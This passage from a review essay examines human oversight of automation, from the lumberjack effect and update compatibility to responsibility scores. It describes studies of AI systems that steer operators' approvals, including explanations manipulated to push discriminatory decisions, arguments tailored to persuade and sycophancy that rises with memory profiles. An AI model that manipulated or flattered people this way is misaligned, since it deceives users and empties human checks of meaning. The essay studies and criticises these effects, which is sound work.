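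The best-known summary of the evidence, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), combined data from 18 experiments to compare systems by degree of automation. The degree is higher when the machine takes on later stages of the work, which run from gathering information through analysis and recommendation to action, and when it does more within a stage. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people's situation awareness and their performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

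Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested the effect on 204 Australian students in a simulated air traffic control task. The students' main job was to spot pairs of aircraft that would come too close and separate them. For half the students, the software highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided which pairs were in real danger and separated those. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In both groups, the software handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six, which the students then had to find and resolve without help.

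Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts. At 510 knots, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, roughly a third of the five-mile minimum separation. The groups did not differ reliably in the share of missed conflicts they eventually resolved. Students trusted the more automated system considerably more. Their workload tended to be lower with it, as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.

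Griffiths and colleagues also paused the task every three minutes and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement on ten-point scales. Each one-point rise in workload above a student's own average made them 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict, and each one-point rise in fatigue made them 1.40 times less likely. A one-point rise in trust made them 1.36 times more likely to resolve it, but an earlier experiment by the same group had found that people reacted more slowly as their trust rose. Several other results from that experiment also failed to replicate. It therefore seems too early to base an adaptation policy on any of these ratings except perhaps workload and fatigue, and workload had shown no effect in the earlier experiment.

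The lumberjack effect also calls for caution. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data of this kind can predict performance in any reasonably complex workplace, because they regard such systems as essentially unpredictable. The students had only about an hour of training and practice, and their automation failed one time in five, far more often than anyone would accept in a real control room. Professionals' greater experience would probably help them recover, but rarer failures might make recovery harder because people would have less reason to expect one, so I would not predict the net effect.

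Even so, the findings suggest that adding automation when the controller is busy moves her towards the arrangement in which people recover more slowly from failures. Her high workload also makes her more likely to miss a failure at that point. The adaptive automation may then reduce her workload, as intended. But if it fails, an inquiry should not compare her with a controller who had been separating those aircraft by hand throughout.

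### Updates and compatibility

An update can cause the same trouble even if it makes the machine more accurate. In Bansal and colleagues' example, the hospital's program is 95% accurate when the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so she may now make wrong decisions about the kind of patients she used to judge correctly.

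To measure this, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose that the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90, but on only 70 of the original 80:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |
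| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Compatibility = 70 / 80 = 0.875

The new version corrects all 20 of the old errors but makes ten new ones. An operator who had learned exactly when to trust the old version would have accepted its answer on 80 cases and correctly worked out the other 20 herself, so the team would have made no mistakes. If she keeps the same habits after the update, she will trust the machine on ten cases where it fails and spend time on 20 that it would now get right. The team's error rate then rises from zero to 10%, even though the machine's has halved.

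Real operators are less perfect than this, so Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with online workers in a game. An AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective, and the worker either accepted its answer or gave up any reward for that object to have the correct answer computed. Marvin's errors followed a pattern that workers could learn from feedback, such as always being wrong about blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did better if the update introduced no new errors, but an update that introduced new errors left them doing worse than teams whose Marvin had never improved.

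The game's payoffs help explain this. A correct acceptance earned 4 cents, a wrong one cost 16, and computing the answer earned nothing. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would have earned an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the update was therefore worth at most 15 cents to such a worker, less than the penalty for one wrong acceptance. Bansal and colleagues chose a high penalty to imitate high-stakes work. An incompatible update may well be worth having where mistakes have minor consequences.

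Ordinary training does not protect compatibility, because it takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths. The larger training sets improved every model, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new version failed on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic update, so these figures may overstate the problem for a mature product.

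Their remedy is to add a penalty for new errors during training:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

The developer sets λ, where zero leaves the training unchanged and one makes every new error count double. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

The score also counts every new error equally, including errors on cases where a particular operator never trusted the machine. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore fits the update to the individual user. In one test, household categories such as "wife" and "own-child" stood in for users. The best method for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 4% to 60%, but some methods made it worse for some users. Personal updates would also make accountability harder,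 because two controllers at neighbouring desks could have different versions of the same tool. Neither could then rely on the other's experience of it, and an investigator would have to establish which version each had.

This helps only if someone compares the two versions before release, and regulators may have their own conditions for approving the change. If a system learns during use, developers would have to save a copy at intervals, test the current version against the saved one and tell the operator where the new errors are.

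### Adaptive and adaptable control

Adaptive systems change the division of work themselves, while adaptable systems let the operator change it. Some systems fall between the two. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects.

Porat and colleagues summarise some relevant experiments on controlling several drones at once. Ruff and colleagues asked operators of simulated remote vehicles to find targets, and performance was clearly better under management by consent than under management by exception or manual control. Cummings and colleagues varied how often an automated planner revised its plans for a group of unmanned vehicles, and found that rapid revision could create a high workload and worsen overall performance. So a planner that keeps improving its plan can make the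 team perform worse, because the operator has to keep up with each revision.

Calhoun and colleagues tried a more adaptable design, in which pilots switched between four control modes, from manual control to high-level "plays". The results were promising, and the participants wanted more flexibility, including several modes within one task. But mixing modes may be risky. In another experiment by Calhoun's group, operators performed better when two closely linked tasks, assigning sensors to vehicles and planning the vehicles' routes, had the same level of automation. Matching the levels made it easier to keep track of which mode each task was in.

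As Porat and colleagues describe them, none of these experiments had people do the same job twice, once with the machine choosing the level of automation and once choosing it themselves, so they can't show which arrangement is better overall for performance, workload or awareness. The likely trade-off is that an operator who makes a change herself knows it has happened, but deciding on it takes attention, and she will most need help when she has least attention to spare. If an adaptive system makes the change, she doesn't have to decide on it, but she has to find out for herself what the result is.

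One objection to adaptable control is that people may not know when they need help. The ratings that Griffiths and colleagues collected are somewhat reassuring. Students who said their workload was higher than usual went on to miss more conflicts, so they could apparently tell that something was different. But the simulation stopped while they answered, and a working controller doesn't get that pause. She might also notice that she is overloaded and still not think of changing the automation.

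Design guidance tends to favour operator control. The National Academies cite NASA work that sets out three principles for human-machine teams, one of which is that the operator directs who does what. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend that machines defer to people and adjust their own level of involvement. They drew this advice from 120 articles and refined it with feedback from 21 practitioners, so it reflects informed opinion about good design more than measured effects on operators.

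Adaptable control has a clear advantage for accountability. An operator who chose to hand over six aircraft could have kept them, so she largely meets the control condition. When the machine reassigns them, she meets it only if she notices the change and has the time and authority to reverse it. Making a change herself is still not enough if she doesn't know what it will do. The Asiana trainee switched off automatic speed control himself, but he didn't know that moving the levers would do that.

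Management by consent may be a reasonable compromise, provided the request specifies what will change. Suppose the controller's display showed the prompt "Hide low-priority alerts?" and she pressed yes. She would know the filter was on and could have refused it, but she still would not know which alerts it was hiding.

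## Can a system that models its operator steer the operator's decisions?

The controller's answer to the prompt "Hide low-priority alerts?" is a check on the machine because she is more likely to refuse a bad proposal than a good one. But a system with a model of her can estimate what makes her say yes. It might learn from its records that she approves nearly everything during a shift handover, or that she rarely refuses a proposal that mentions saving fuel. If its developers have set it to get proposals approved, it can time or justify them accordingly, and her approval will depend less and less on whether the proposals are good.

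Suppose a machine gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. With plain explanations, the controller accepts 81 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Fewer than 5% of the 85 she accepts are wrong, so her check has roughly halved the error rate. Now suppose the machine shows whichever explanation is most likely to make her accept its advice, and she accepts 88 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. More than 9% of the accepted advice is now wrong, almost as much as if nobody had checked it, though the log would still show a human approval for every action.

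### Changing only the explanation

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether a fairly crude model of human behaviour is enough to steer people's decisions. Participants made four kinds of yes-or-no judgement: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. Each time, an AI recommended an answer, with an explanation showing how much each feature, such as the defendant's age or a particular word, had counted towards it.

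The researchers first recorded how 272 people responded to recommendations with various explanations. They used these records to build a model that correctly predicted a person's final answer 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. It modeled people in general and used no information about the individual.

Another 1,189 people then did the same tasks with help from the same AI, and only the explanations differed. Some people saw a standard explanation from one of two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME. Others saw an explanation that Li and Yin had adjusted, using the behaviour model, to push them towards a chosen answer. An adjusted explanation still had to support the AI's recommendation on balance, but it was not otherwise based on the AI's actual reasons.

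| | Income | Reoffending | Biased text | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 76% | 62% | 79% | 86% |
| People shown SHAP | 86 | 89 | 60 | 88 |
| People shown LIME | 65 | 71 | 59 | 85 |
| People shown harmful adjustments | 82 | 92 | 71 | 65 |
| People shown helpful adjustments | 77 | 84 | 69 | 46 |
| Effect of harmful adjustments | Less fair | Less fair | Less fair | Borderline |
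| Effect of helpful adjustments | More accurate | More accurate | More accurate | No reliable change |

The harmful adjustments were designed to make people's decisions discriminatory. In the reoffending task, for example, they pushed people to predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Li and Yin measured unfairness as the gap between groups in false positives, such as predicting that someone will reoffend who does not, and in false negatives, which are the reverse. The adjustments significantly widened the false-positive gap in the income and reoffending tasks and the false-negative gap in the biased-text task. Only one of the two measures showed a clear effect in each task, which is weaker evidence than the paper's statement that people are "easily influenced" suggests. The paper reports the effect sizes only in charts.

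To make the helpful adjustments, the researchers estimated the best answer by combining the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what a person would have decided alone. They then changed the explanation to lead people to that answer. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, people given the standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

Few participants seem to have noticed anything odd. They rated the adjusted explanations about the same as the standard ones on qualities such as usefulness, transparency and how far the explanations made them trust the AI. The main exception was the toxic-text task, where people trusted the AI less with harmful adjustments than with LIME. But nobody asked participants directly whether an explanation looked wrong, so we don't know how many suspected something. They also had no unadjusted explanation to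 compare with theirs, and a working operator usually wouldn't have one either.

Suppose an inquiry asked one of these participants why she had predicted that a defendant would reoffend. She might honestly point to the features the explanation emphasised, even though the AI had given them little weight. She was free to disagree with the AI, so she seems to meet the control condition. It is less clear that she meets the knowledge condition, because she was mistaken about what the AI's prediction was based on and had no practical way to find out.

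### Advice in the controller's own style

Li and Yin's model treated everyone alike, but a machine can also learn how one person works and give advice in that person's style. Air traffic control suits this approach because controllers can separate the same two aircraft in several acceptable ways. In an earlier project called MUFASA, researchers showed each of 16 controllers replays of their own solutions, disguised as machine advice. The controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice, and responded to it faster.

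A European project called MAHALO then asked whether advice should match the controller's style, explain itself, or both. Westin, Borst and colleagues report its main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers took part, but two had faulty data, so the analysis covers 32 (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden). Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand (six traffic scenarios, six times each). Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent through 18 short runs. In each run, it advised turning one aircraft to avoid a conflict, and the controller could accept the advice or change it. The Swedish controllers could also reject it outright.

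The advice came from three models. The personal model copied the individual controller's habits, and the group model copied those of the whole group of controllers. The optimised model did not use the controllers' preferences and searched for a solution that kept the aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes. Each model's advice was shown at three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only a line for the new heading, the middle added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest also gave a written reason, including how far apart the aircraft would pass. Combining the three models, three levels and two traffic scenarios gave the 18 runs.

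Controllers rated their agreement with each piece of advice from 0 to 100. The pattern was different in each of the four cases:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Optimised advice rated above personal and group | No overall difference between the three |
| Sweden | Personal and optimised advice rated above group | Personal and group advice rated above optimised |

Personal advice was never rated above both alternatives, though it shared the highest ratings in both Swedish scenarios. In Italian scenario A, controllers altered the passing distance by an average of 1.62 nautical miles when the advice imitated them, but by only 0.54 when it came from the optimised model. The other benefits of personal advice were inconsistent. In one scenario, Swedish controllers responded to it faster than to group advice. Workload differed in only one of the four cases, where it tended to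 rise as advice became less personal.

One likely reason is that the personal models were not very good. The team had planned to train a model on each controller's solutions but had too little data, so they built the personal models by hand from patterns in each controller's solutions. Many controllers had no consistent pattern. When the same conflict recurred, they might turn a different aircraft or turn the same one the other way. The optimised model also behaved differently in the two countries. In Italy it gave advice early, with passing distances of about 7 nautical miles, while in Sweden it gave advice later, with a target of more than 10. The results are therefore a poor test of how well an accurate personal model would work.

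Transparency had no significant main effect, though responses were, if anything, less favourable with more detail. In Italian scenario B, agreement with group advice rose with more detail, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell. Westin and colleagues think this is because the detail helped controllers see the intended passing distance and compare it with the one they preferred.

To explore this, they split the controllers into two halves by how close their usual passing distance was to the optimised model's. In Italian scenario B at the highest level of detail, the typical controller in the closer half left the distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. Each half had only nine controllers, or seven in Sweden, and the team made many comparisons, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

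Westin and colleagues sensibly argue that transparency should aim at understanding, so that the controller can judge whether the advice suits the situation. A good explanation should therefore make people less willing to accept bad advice, although designers often hope that explanations will increase acceptance. If Westin and colleagues are right, the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether an explanation worked. We also need to know which advice people turned down. MAHALO doesn't provide this information, because it measured how controllers responded to advice but not how well they caught mistakes in it.

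The project team also warn that personalised advice may drive an operator to solve a problem in a particular way (*Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, an official summary on the European Commission's CORDIS service). MAHALO's agent always turned one aircraft, whereas some controllers would have turned both slightly. Once the advice is on the screen, it becomes a reference point for the controller's own judgement, even if she changes the details. It can also add to her work, because she has to compare it with her own plan.

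### Arguments tailored to the listener

A system can also personalise the argument for its advice while keeping the advice the same. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested this in *Annie, Are You Okay?* with 240 Americans who had some investing experience. Participants ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed the ranking with an AI and then ranked them again. The researchers used real but anonymous companies and chose them so that any order was defensible. They also decided in advance which ranking the AI would argue for, and the AI presented it as its own judgement.

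For half the participants, the AI connected its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their occupation, age, income and household, while the evidence about the companies stayed the same. Of these participants, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. On average, they also moved further towards the AI's ranking, but only by about one extra swap of neighbouring companies for every four people. Matching the AI's tone to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

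Participants could tell that the AI had tailored its arguments to them and said it had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. A firm that checked its AI adviser only through customer ratings would have missed the change in people's decisions. The AI occasionally reminded all participants that the decision was theirs, but this evidently didn't cancel the effect of the tailoring.

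Participants in the experiment were not investing real money, and the tailoring did not measurably change how likely they said they were to invest in each company. Rahman and colleagues also cite studies in which political messages tailored to a voter's profile persuaded people no better than untargeted ones. Tailored arguments may work better when facts about a person bear on the choice, as age and income do on an investment. If so, the facts that make tailoring more useful to a person also make it more effective at steering them.

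### Assistants that remember their users

A machine can also weaken the check by shifting its advice towards what the person already thinks. Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant whether her treatment plan is sound, and the assistant has stored notes on the treatments she favours. If those notes make it more likely to agree, its answer partly repeats her own opinion. She might later sincerely tell an inquiry that she had sought a second opinion, even though the one she got was not fully independent of her own.

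*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied this with real conversations. Thirty-eight US students used a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five language models ten personal dilemmas, based on posts to a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted how often a model's reply did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. When the models had no information about the user, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

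The researchers then added a memory profile, a summary of the user drawn from the conversations. The rate rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Supplying the full conversations had a much smaller effect on the first three models, between 2 and 12 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may have mattered more than the information about the user.

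In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written for invented users. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when a model endorsed a claim that it should have corrected or qualified, since users are sometimes right. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the effect depends on the profile fitting the user.

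All 14 models became more agreeable, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was almost the same for high-stakes claims as for medium-stakes ones. Because the researchers designed the messages to invite agreement, the figures measure how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often this happens in ordinary use. Developers have also released newer models since. Still, the variation between models suggests that a model can have a memory without becoming much more agreeable.

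This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of replies, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people slightly preferred the more validating reply, though often in cases where validation was appropriate. The automated judges that score replies during training can also encourage flattery. When the researchers had an AI write scoring rules for "social harmony", without mentioning flattery, the rules rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on rules for 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to favour flattery. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when they trained it on rules for the opposite values.

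### When help becomes steering

There is a case for personalisation. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that controllers rejected some valid solutions only because these did not match their own way of working. Assessing an unfamiliar solution also takes effort that a busy controller may not have to spare. *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?* (Blaha and Morris, 2023) draws on a survey of more than 1,100 users of smart technology, who most valued reliability, competence and communication in a machine teammate. Blaha and Morris think that tailoring a system to what each user values could improve reliance and common ground, but they warn that it could also lead people to rely on the system too much.

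A system meant to help people can still steer them toward wrong decisions. Li and Yin used the same method for both kinds of adjustment and changed only the answer they wanted people to give. In the reoffending task, the answer meant to help was correct for only 61% of the cases they checked, so people who always followed it would have misjudged about two defendants in five.

When the researchers' combined estimate contradicted the AI, the helpful version of the system still displayed the AI's recommendation and used the explanation to make people doubt it. Telling them that the recommendation was probably wrong would have been simpler and more honest. They could then have weighed that warning themselves and mentioned it later if someone asked them to justify the decision.

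A better test is whether the personalisation helps people tell good advice from bad. Showing a controller the passing distance in the format she reads fastest should help her accept sound advice and refuse unsound advice. Showing her the reason she finds hardest to resist will make her accept more of both, as in the example of the 100 pieces of advice. Developers can test for this by including known errors in a trial and comparing how many of those errors people catch with and without personalisation. They should also check that the system actually used the reasons it displays, since an operator who repeats an invented reason can't give a true account of the decision.

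On this test, some of Cocchioni and colleagues' recommendations look risky. They suggest that more personalised systems may need less transparency. This may be fine for acceptance, but a controller is probably least inclined to question advice that resembles her own thinking, and a model that copies her style can also copy her bad habits. They also recommend that a system explain itself when its solution differs from the operator's preference, which is useful but doesn't cover cases where both make the same mistake. Finally, they recommend giving advice before the operator has decided. This saves her effort, but it means she never forms a separate judgement to compare with the advice.

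The usual remedy is disclosure, but the evidence suggests that a simple notice is not enough. Rahman and colleagues' participants knew the AI was tailoring its arguments and changed their rankings anyway. The same paper cites research in which personalised messages remained more persuasive than generic ones even after people learned of the personalisation. But participants in the stock experiment did not know that the AI's ranking had been fixed in advance. Telling them might have made more difference, because it is more useful to know which choice an adviser is steering you towards than to know that it has studied you.

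A notice such as "explanations are personalised for you" is too general to help, as is the line in the training manual that says the display may hide alerts. Rahman and colleagues recommend making the AI's goals visible and letting users control personalisation. An assistant could offer the doctor an answer that ignores its stored notes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a similar suggestion, which is to leave profiles out when a task calls for factual correction.

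A controller in a control room may have only seconds to respond, which is too little time to compare two versions of the same advice. So people who can see what the system is set to achieve have to do most of the checking before it goes into service. If the developers rewarded the system for getting the controller's approval and she had no way of knowing this, they have more to explain than she does when she approves something she should have refused.

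## How much of a joint decision is the person's own?

In the example of the 100 pieces of advice, the controller accepted 85 when the explanations were plain and 97 when the machine chose its explanations to persuade her. The log recorded her approvals in both cases, but not how much she had added to what the machine would have done without her.

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to quantify a person's share of a joint decision. Their score measures only causal responsibility, not whether the person's choice was good or whether anyone deserves blame.

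### What the machine leaves open

The score uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain we are about something before we observe it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, because we can nearly always guess the result correctly. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one thing once we know another.

Let Y be the machine's classification, such as "alarm" or "no alarm", and X the person's action. Then

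Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is our uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's classification. The score is 0 if the classification completely determines her action, and 1 if her action is statistically independent of it.

To calculate the numerator from a log, we subtract the machine's entropy from the joint entropy of the person and the machine, so H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y). An earlier preprint, Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, misprints this as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is the uncertainty about the machine once we know what the person did. The two formulas give the same result when H(X) and H(Y) are equal, so a simple test case where they are equal won't reveal the mistake.

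Suppose that the machine raises an alarm half the time and that the controller is equally likely to depart from it whether or not there is an alarm. She then acts in half the cases, so H(X) is one bit. If she follows the machine 80% of the time, her score is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72

At 95% the score falls to 0.29, and at 99% to 0.08. If the advice in the opening example was evenly divided between two actions, the persuasive explanations cut her score from 0.61 to 0.19. But her score would have fallen just as much if the machine had become more accurate and she had sensibly learned to trust it more.

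### A responsible job with little influence

Douer and Meyer's main example is an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or not, while a human operator makes the final decision. The operator has a separate source of information about each object. They model an ideal operator, who knows how accurate the machine is and gives its classification exactly the right weight.

The operator's score depends largely on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from other objects, an ability that signal detection theory calls sensitivity. If the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, the score drops below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. If the two are equally good, the score is between 40% and 60%. If they are equally poor, it is between 60% and 80%, because poor advice gives the operator little reason to change a decision.

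So a person can have the job and the authority to overrule the machine and still make very little difference to what happens. Douer and Meyer therefore conclude, like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, that having a human in the loop is not enough.

They also find that the score can be the same whether the machine waits for approval or acts unless someone stops it, because the same information goes into the decision either way. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) treats the difference between these two arrangements as a basic causal one. It defines a person as in the loop only if the process can't produce a decision without them, and as on the loop if they stand outside the process and can correct it. An operator who approves every launch is therefore in the loop but has a ResQu score of zero.

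*Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) reports that people tended to contribute less when they supervised automated decisions than when the automation only advised them. A designer who relied only on the theoretical score could miss this difference, but a score calculated from people's actual choices should show it.

### Students who should have copied the light

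The 2019 preprint reports two experiments at Tel Aviv University. In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw each item as a rectangle and had to accept or reject it. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so students couldn't be sure from length alone whether an item was defective. An automated aid also turned a small square red if it classified the item as defective and green if it didn't.

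The overlap was large for half the students, which made them weak inspectors, and small for the other half. Every student worked with both a weak aid (right 69% of the time) and a strong one (right 87% of the time).

In the second experiment, 30 students acted as weak inspectors and used two strong aids. One aid had the same priorities as the students. The researchers had set the other to avoid missing defects almost regardless of how many false alarms it gave, so it showed red for about 80% of items, and only about half of those were defective.

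The theoretical score below is for an ideal inspector, and the measured score comes from the students' choices. The subjective score is the students' average rating, from 1 to 7, on three questions about how much they relied on the aid and whether they could have done as well without it.

| | Theoretical | Measured | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak student, strong aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
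| Strong student, weak aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong student, strong aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the theoretical and measured scores had a correlation of 0.98, which mostly means that the model put the conditions in roughly the right order. When weak students used a strong aid with the same priorities, the model predicted a score of 12%, but the students scored 46% in one experiment and 43% in the other. In the worked example, 12% corresponds to following the aid about 98% of the time and 46% to about 90%, so eight more overrides in every 100 decisions nearly quadruple the score.

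Because of those overrides, the weak students performed worse with the strong aid than the aid did alone. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. Douer and Meyer think the students overestimated their own ability. An organisation that required its operators to reach a minimum score might therefore encourage mistakes.

The students' ratings followed the measured scores closely, but the ratings depended more on how good the aid seemed than on how much the student had contributed. The questions also asked about reliance, and a student who reported relying on the aid might still feel responsible for letting a defective item through. How other people would assign the blame is a separate question. The students also learned after every item whether they had been right, which controllers and doctors rarely do.

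### Information of her own

An operator who knows only what the machine displays can either copy its decision or guess. To improve on the machine's decisions, she needs information the machine doesn't have. The students had the rectangles, a controller might hear a pilot's voice on the radio, and a doctor might have examined the patient.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of a source on its own from its marginal value, which is how much it adds to what the decision-maker already knows. An AI system can become more accurate and still have little marginal value if it has improved only at things the doctor could already tell. The same applies to the doctor's contribution.

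Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a laboratory result is six times as likely in patients who have it. The result raises the probability of disease from 10% to 40%. If the doctor's examination provides independent evidence of the same strength, the probability rises to 80%. If she only rereads the laboratory report and agrees with the machine, she adds no new evidence, and the probability stays at 40%.

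People often have useful information to add. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compared several image-recognition models with human judgements. Each model captured at least 20% of the total available information value that the human decisions had left unused. The human decisions also contained useful information that the models lacked.

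An adaptive display can remove this advantage without changing the operator's formal authority. If it hides the raw readings when she is busy and shows only the machine's conclusion, she can still overrule the machine but has less information to base that decision on. This is one reason to keep some independent evidence on the display.

### What the score can't distinguish

A hypothetical machine is right 90 times in 100, and two controllers each override it five times. One overrides five of its ten errors, which raises accuracy to 95%. The other overrides it at random, which lowers expected accuracy to about 86%. In the symmetric case, both score 0.29. A controller who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1.

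A controller who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would score 0, because we could predict her every choice from its recommendations. It would be odd to say she contributed nothing to those decisions.

Careful people can also score low. Suppose the controller never looks at the machine's output, and she and the machine are each right 99% of the time, with independent errors. They will agree on about 98% of cases. She made every decision herself, but her score is about 0.14 because the formula attributes to the machine whatever her decisions have in common with its output.

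This makes sense if "unique contribution" means what would be lost by replacing her with the machine. Very little would be lost, since 98% of the decisions would stay the same. But this is a strange measure of whether the decisions were hers, because two doctors who independently reach the same diagnosis have both made it.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, count the overlap the other way. To measure how much of a text written with AI came from the user, they divided the information it shares with the user's input by its total information. An editing request scored 93%, for example, and a creative-writing request 16%. Human judges agreed with the measure's ranking in 96% of 1,500 pairs, which excluded close cases. On this kind of ratio, the controller who never looked at the machine would score 1.

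Xie and colleagues warn against treating their measure as a measure of creativity or authorship. A similar warning applies to ResQu. A low score is a good reason to ask whether a person had any real influence, but it can't show whether she paid attention.

A score would also be easy to manipulate if people knew how it was calculated. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines how agents should choose their strategies if they know how responsibility will be attributed. A controller could occasionally override the machine on minor decisions to appear involved, or follow it every time to avoid blame.

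### Judging a single decision

An inquiry into a single decision needs more than an average over thousands of them. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through unauthorised trading after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right. Many warning systems raise so many false alarms that ignoring a warning can be reasonable.

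For a single event, they propose measuring both the person's share of the information behind the decision and how reasonable the action was given that information.

In their example, an alert system reports a signal. Signals occur in 20% of cases, and the alert alone would raise the probability of a signal to 72%. But the person's observation alone would put it at 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. Because this is much closer to the person's estimate than to the machine's, the person's share of the information is 79%.

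The person rejects the alert, and the signal turns out to be real. Rejecting it was still the right choice at the time, with an expected payoff of 7.6 against −8.4 for accepting. Rejecting the alert would be wrong in 8% of such cases. An inquiry could easily miss that the person was the main source of the information and still did nothing unreasonable.

The 79% is the share an ideal reasoner would have had, since nobody can observe how the person actually weighed the evidence. The measure of reasonableness has a different weakness. It is calculated as

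e^(expected payoff of the chosen action − expected payoff of the best action)

Accepting the alert would have scored e^(−16), which is practically zero. If we count the payoffs in tens of dollars instead of dollars, the score becomes e^(−1.6), or about 20%, even though the decision is the same. An inquiry would therefore have to justify its choice of units before using the score.

The share of information is easier to work out for the controller with the hidden alert. If all her information about the aircraft's altitude came from the machine, her share is zero. Her share would be higher if the pilot had mentioned the altitude on the radio a minute earlier.

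### What would have happened otherwise

Other researchers attribute responsibility by asking what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Douer and Meyer discuss a simple version, which sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1). N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that person's action decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch before one vote could decide the result, so each voter scores 1/6. A controller who makes the final decision is always decisive, so she scores 1 even if she approves everything.

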